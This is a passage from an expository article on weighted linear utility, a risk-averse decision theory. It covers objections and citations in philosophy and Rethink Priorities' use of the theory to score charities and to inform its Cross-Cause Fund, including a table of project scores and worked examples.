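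A follower of WLU might judge each choice as it comes instead of judging whole plans. But then they will sometimes abandon plans they preferred at the start, as in the coin toss followed by a choice. Rachael Briggs raised this problem for REU, arguing that its followers can turn down useful information, and a bonus with it, to stop their later selves from choosing differently. Buchak replied that if a person's self at each time is a separate chooser, the better plan isn't available to any of those selves. However, Wilkinson shows that people who take their later choices as given will still tend toward risk neutrality early in a long series.

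### When outcomes are whole lives

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that the case for REU rests on small problems such as Allais's, where "$1 million" counts as a final outcome. They argue that REU is by nature a theory about outcomes that include everything a person cares about. One natural way of rewriting Allais's gambles in those terms makes the version of REU in Buchak's book risk-seeking. Buchak replied in the same journal issue.

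The trouble arises because dividing an outcome into finer possibilities can change a gamble's REU. In her earlier reply to Briggs, Buchak shows that one can safely group possibilities if everything in one group is at least as good as everything in the next. Her example is frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed possibility is worse than every uncursed one, so one can safely group by curse but not by topping. This condition is little help with Allais's prizes, because some lives without $1 million go better than some lives with it.

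WLU avoids this difficulty because one can replace any group of possibilities with two numbers, its average weight and its own WLU value, which stay the same whatever else the gamble contains. But when the outcomes are whole lives, a person's preferences between gambles depend on how good their life is without the prizes. Suppose life without a prize has a utility of 10,000, and the prizes add 100 and 150. With the square-root weights, Allais's 89/10/1 gamble now adds about 104, against 100 for the certain million. The person takes the gamble, so WLU no longer produces the preferences that were supposed to count against EU. Bottomley and Williamson could restore them with weights that fall steeply just above 10,000, but they would then have to explain what is special about that level, and why someone with a better or worse life should have different weights.

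## Who has cited the paper and who has used it

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists eight works that cite Bottomley and Williamson's article. They include papers on social choice, incomplete preferences and the measurement of probability, in which WLU comes up but is not the main topic. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares ways of spending charitable money, has made the fullest use of the theory by building WLU into its models.

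### Citations in philosophy

Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, asks whether someone choosing a policy can care only about people's welfare and still respect their attitudes to risk. Suppose a safe policy gives two people a welfare of 5 each, while under a risky one a coin flip decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. If both people prefer the risky policy, respecting their wishes makes it the better one. Its two possible outcomes are equally good, so both must be better than 5 each. If both people prefer the safe policy, then by the same reasoning 5 each must be better than either unequal outcome. The welfare levels are the same in both cases, so something other than welfare must affect how good the outcomes are.

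The argument requires that people can rationally be either cautious or bold about welfare. Cibinel cites Bottomley and Williamson here, alongside John Broome and Buchak, and says that orthodox decision theory and its rivals all allow both attitudes. A follower of WLU with the square-root weights values a coin flip for 0 or 10 at about 1.9, so they choose the safe policy. But a follower of EU can choose it too, if their utility is, say, the square root of their welfare. The citation therefore doesn't support Bottomley and Williamson's complaint that EU is too strict.

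Cibinel also mentions Andreas Mogensen, who in 2024 drew a different lesson from related results. Mogensen takes them to show that the reason for respecting people's preferences about risky policies is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Mogensen's argument concerns Buchak's theory, but the two-person example works equally well with WLU.

Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, comes closer to testing WLU. Lederman imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but can't always rank one against the other. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She isn't indifferent either, since she would still have no preference if either trade were slightly better. A coin flip between the two trades would give her, on average,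 one more of each. Lederman shows that she must want the flip if she obeys Independence and is neutral about risks that involve only marbles or only matchsticks, even though it seems that she need not want it, because she prefers neither of its results to what she has.

Lederman considers in a footnote whether a theory of risk aversion could supply a weaker principle to replace Independence. Buchak's theory ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, so it is unclear how to apply it to someone who cannot rank them. The mathematics behind WLU does not need a complete ranking, and Edi Karni and Nan Zhou worked out a version without one in 2021.

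Betweenness would also block Lederman's argument partway through. The argument first combines two gambles, one for matchsticks and one for marbles, that Mira regards as exactly as good as what she has. Betweenness allows this. The argument later takes the coin flip between the two trades and replaces each trade with an equally good gamble. Betweenness doesn't allow this step, because Mira is not indifferent between the two trades.

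Lederman does not know whether Betweenness is consistent with the other principles. Even if it is, someone would still have to explain why Independence fails for Mira, who is neutral about risk. Bottomley and Williamson's premise about stakes can't explain this, because it concerns people who become more cautious as the stakes grow. But if WLU can handle people who cannot rank every outcome, it has an advantage over REU that does not depend on any view about Allais's choices.

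In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2024) raises a puzzle about advice. Decision theorists often work out a person's probabilities from their preferences among bets, assuming that the person maximizes expected utility. Advising that person to maximize expected utility is then useless, because the method only works for people who already do. Neth adds in a footnote that the same puzzle arises for REU and WLU. To advise someone with either theory, we need to know their probabilities and utilities, and perhaps their risk function, without assuming that they already follow the theory.

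Neth's solution starts from simpler evidence. If someone would rather stake a good prize on rain than on snow, they think rain is more likely. This inference also works for people who follow WLU, because making the better prize more likely in a two-prize gamble always raises the gamble's value, whatever the weights. But the method reveals only their probabilities, not how to divide the rest of their preferences between utilities and weights, which is the harder problem for WLU.

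### Comparing charities

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities applies WLU to nine projects. The two global health projects are the Against Malaria Foundation and lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries. The three farmed animal projects are stunning shrimp before slaughter, a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms, and campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The other four aim to prevent existential catastrophes. Duffy models a "conservative" project and a "risky" one twice each, with effects lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. The risky project is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but has a higher expected value.

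Duffy separates three kinds of risk aversion. The first is a wish to avoid the worst states of the world, which she models with REU. The second is difference-making risk aversion, a dislike of the chance that one's own donation does nothing or causes harm. The third is ambiguity aversion, or wariness about acting when the probabilities are unclear. She models difference-making risk aversion with WLU and with a rank-based method that she and Hayley Clatterbuck adapted from Buchak's theory. In both models, an existential-risk project does good only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

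The table shows Duffy's revised November 2023 scores at moderate levels of risk aversion. Each score is the order of magnitude of the value per $1,000, so a score of 3 means 1,000 units of value. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Difference made, WLU | Difference made, rank-based | State of the world, REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, long-term | 5.0 | −5.4 | −5.3 | 4.3 |
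| Existential risk, conservative, long-term | 4.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 3.9 |
| Existential risk, risky, near-term | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 2.3 |
| Existential risk, conservative, near-term | 2.8 | −1.6 | −1.8 | 1.9 |
| Ammonia in shrimp farms | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Shrimp stunning | 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
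| Road safety laws | 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.87 | – |

The long-term risky project goes from a gain of about 100,000 units to a loss of about 250,000 under WLU. The hen campaigns keep about a third of their value, and the Against Malaria Foundation keeps more than half. Duffy warns that the units can differ between columns, so the order of the projects within each column is a better guide than the exact scores. WLU and the rank-based method put the projects in almost the same order. Only shrimp stunning and road safety laws change places, and they are nearly tied under the rank-based method.

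The scores depend far more on what the theory is applied to than on the choice between Buchak's theory and WLU. The last two columns both use Buchak's approach, but the long-term risky project scores −5.3 when only the difference the donor makes counts and 4.3 when the state of the world counts. The definition of making a difference also matters. If lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference in itself, the long-term conservative project scores at least 4.4 even with strong ambiguity aversion. A donor deciding whether to fund such projects therefore has more to gain from settling these questions than from choosing between the two theories.

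The two theories can still give different results at higher levels of caution. The hen campaigns ranked below doing nothing only at the highest level of WLU that Duffy tested, where a small chance of doing great harm outweighed the good done in the vast majority of simulations. Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses or considered judgments. In an earlier version of the table, the long-term conservative project scored −2 under WLU, meaning a loss of hundreds of units instead of thousands.

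### How the model treats harm

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, a guide to the data behind a later project, gives the formula for the weights. A benefit of size v has a weight of 1/(1 + vᶜ), where c sets the degree of caution. Setting c to 1/4 gives Bottomley and Williamson's working example, and 1/2 gives the square-root weights. A harm of size v has a weight of 2 − 1/(1 + vᶜ), which is more than 1 and grows with the harm.

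The guide refers readers to Duffy's report for more detail, so her moderate level of 0.10 is probably a value of c. For benefits alone, this is mild. Suppose the choice is between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the chance if it is at least 1%. With c = 0.10, the chance must be at least about 2.9%, and with the square-root weights, about 25%.

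It is much less mild for harms. Under the formula, a harm of size v has 1 + 2vᶜ times the weight of an equal benefit. With c = 0.10, a harm of 1,000 counts about five times as much as a benefit of 1,000, and a harm of a billion about 17 times as much as an equal benefit. Duffy introduces the subject with an option that has a 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. Its expected value is 18 lives saved, but its WLU value with c = 0.10 is about −18.6, a reversal much like those in the table.

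Lowering c does not remove this effect. At c = 0 every benefit has a weight of 1/2 and every harm a weight of 3/2, so harms still count three times as much. Even with c just above 0, Duffy's example is worth about −9. Rethink Priorities states that WLU becomes ordinary expected value when c is 0, but with these weights that is true only if a project cannot do both good and harm. Duffy finds that small amounts of difference-making risk aversion are enough to make the risky existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing. Under WLU, that result may come partly from the threefold weight on harms rather than from sensitivity to stakes. Duffy reached the same conclusion with the rank-based method, which does not use these weights, so the finding does not rest on them alone.

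This shows how much a result can depend on the choice of weights, which Bottomley and Williamson's theory leaves open. It isn't a defect in WLU itself, because the theory allows many weight functions, including ones whose weights for benefits and harms become equal as caution disappears.

### Using several theories at once

Rethink Priorities' researchers have been cautious about WLU. Clatterbuck used Buchak's approach in related work on helping animals. When a reader asked online why the adjustment should apply to probabilities instead of the value of outcomes, Clatterbuck pointed to Bottomley and Williamson but explained that Buchak's theory was better established and that WLU still had some problems to work out.

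Davis and Wildeford, writing about the organization's plans in 2023, proposed to keep calculating expected value and to use REU and WLU alongside it, to find projects that do well under all three. They gave the hen campaigns as an example. They thought that someone would have to be unreasonably confident in one theory, perhaps more than 90% confident, to ignore what the others recommend. A person equally unsure about expected value, expected value with tiny probabilities rounded down to zero, REU and WLU would give each a credence of 25%.

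They had a further reason for not relying on WLU alone. Risk aversion appeals to charitable donors partly because it might prevent fanaticism, which is letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit override everything else. Davis and Wildeford observe that WLU tends to give long shots negative values in practice, but that neither WLU nor REU rules out fanaticism in principle. For example, under Rethink Priorities' formula with c = 0.10, as with the square-root weights, a large enough benefit can make up for any small probability if there is no chance of harm.

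Davis and Wildeford wrongly describe Betweenness as the principle that the order in which someone receives information should not change their conclusions. Their plan does not use Bottomley and Williamson's argument for Betweenness. They include WLU because it is one reasonable theory among several, and someone who rejects the case against Buchak could accept the plan unchanged.

The 2024 report by Clatterbuck and colleagues on the attitudes to risk that AI agents should have treats WLU similarly. It presents the theory in an appendix as an alternative to REU and reports the objection about Betweenness in a footnote. Under the working example it takes from Bottomley and Williamson, an AI agent handling money would pay up to a third of the prize for a coin flip between $1 and nothing, but only about a twelfth of the prize for one between $10,000 and nothing.

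### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026. The fund pools donations and divides them among other funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities names the series of posts that includes Duffy's report as part of the research behind the fund. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund allocated more than $700,000 in a first round of grants.

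WLU is still in the fund's data. For each fund that might receive money, Rethink Priorities calculates results under eight risk profiles, which are different ways of turning a range of possible effects into a single score. Its user guide lists WLU as one of the eight and credits Bottomley and Williamson. According to the guide, current advice uses only some of the profiles, but the guide doesn't name them.

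The recommended split comes from combining several worldviews. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a worldview as a risk profile together with views on matters such as the moral importance of animals and the value of the far future. A Rethink Priorities staff member told a reader that 14 worldviews influence the split. WLU affects where the money goes only if at least one of these worldviews uses it.

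The fund's numbers are so large that the choice of weights would matter even more than it did in 2023. Some of the modelled effects on existential risk are around 10³² years of human life. At that size, with c = 0.10, a harm would count about 3,200 times as much as an equal benefit.

The worked examples in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* use only two profiles, neither of which is WLU. One is risk-neutral. The other, called "upside skeptical", counts a project's possible results in full up to the 97.5th percentile, gives rapidly less weight to those above it, and ignores the top 0.1%. In one example, a donor with $10 million cares only about people, including those in the far future. Under the neutral profile, all the money goes to Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks. Under the skeptical profile, Sentinel Bio's score becomes negative and all the money goes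 to GiveWell, whose score falls by only about 1%.

This skeptical profile is closer to Buchak's theory than to WLU, because the weight of a result depends on its rank among the project's possible results. It also violates Betweenness. Under its formula, a 5% chance of 1,000 units of value is worth as much as 28.9 units for certain. A coin toss between the two is worth only about 18.1 units, because it cuts the chance of 1,000 to 2.5%, all of which falls in the range that the profile discounts. A donor who agrees with Bottomley and Williamson about Betweenness therefore has a reason to object to the profile, even if they also distrust optimistic estimates.
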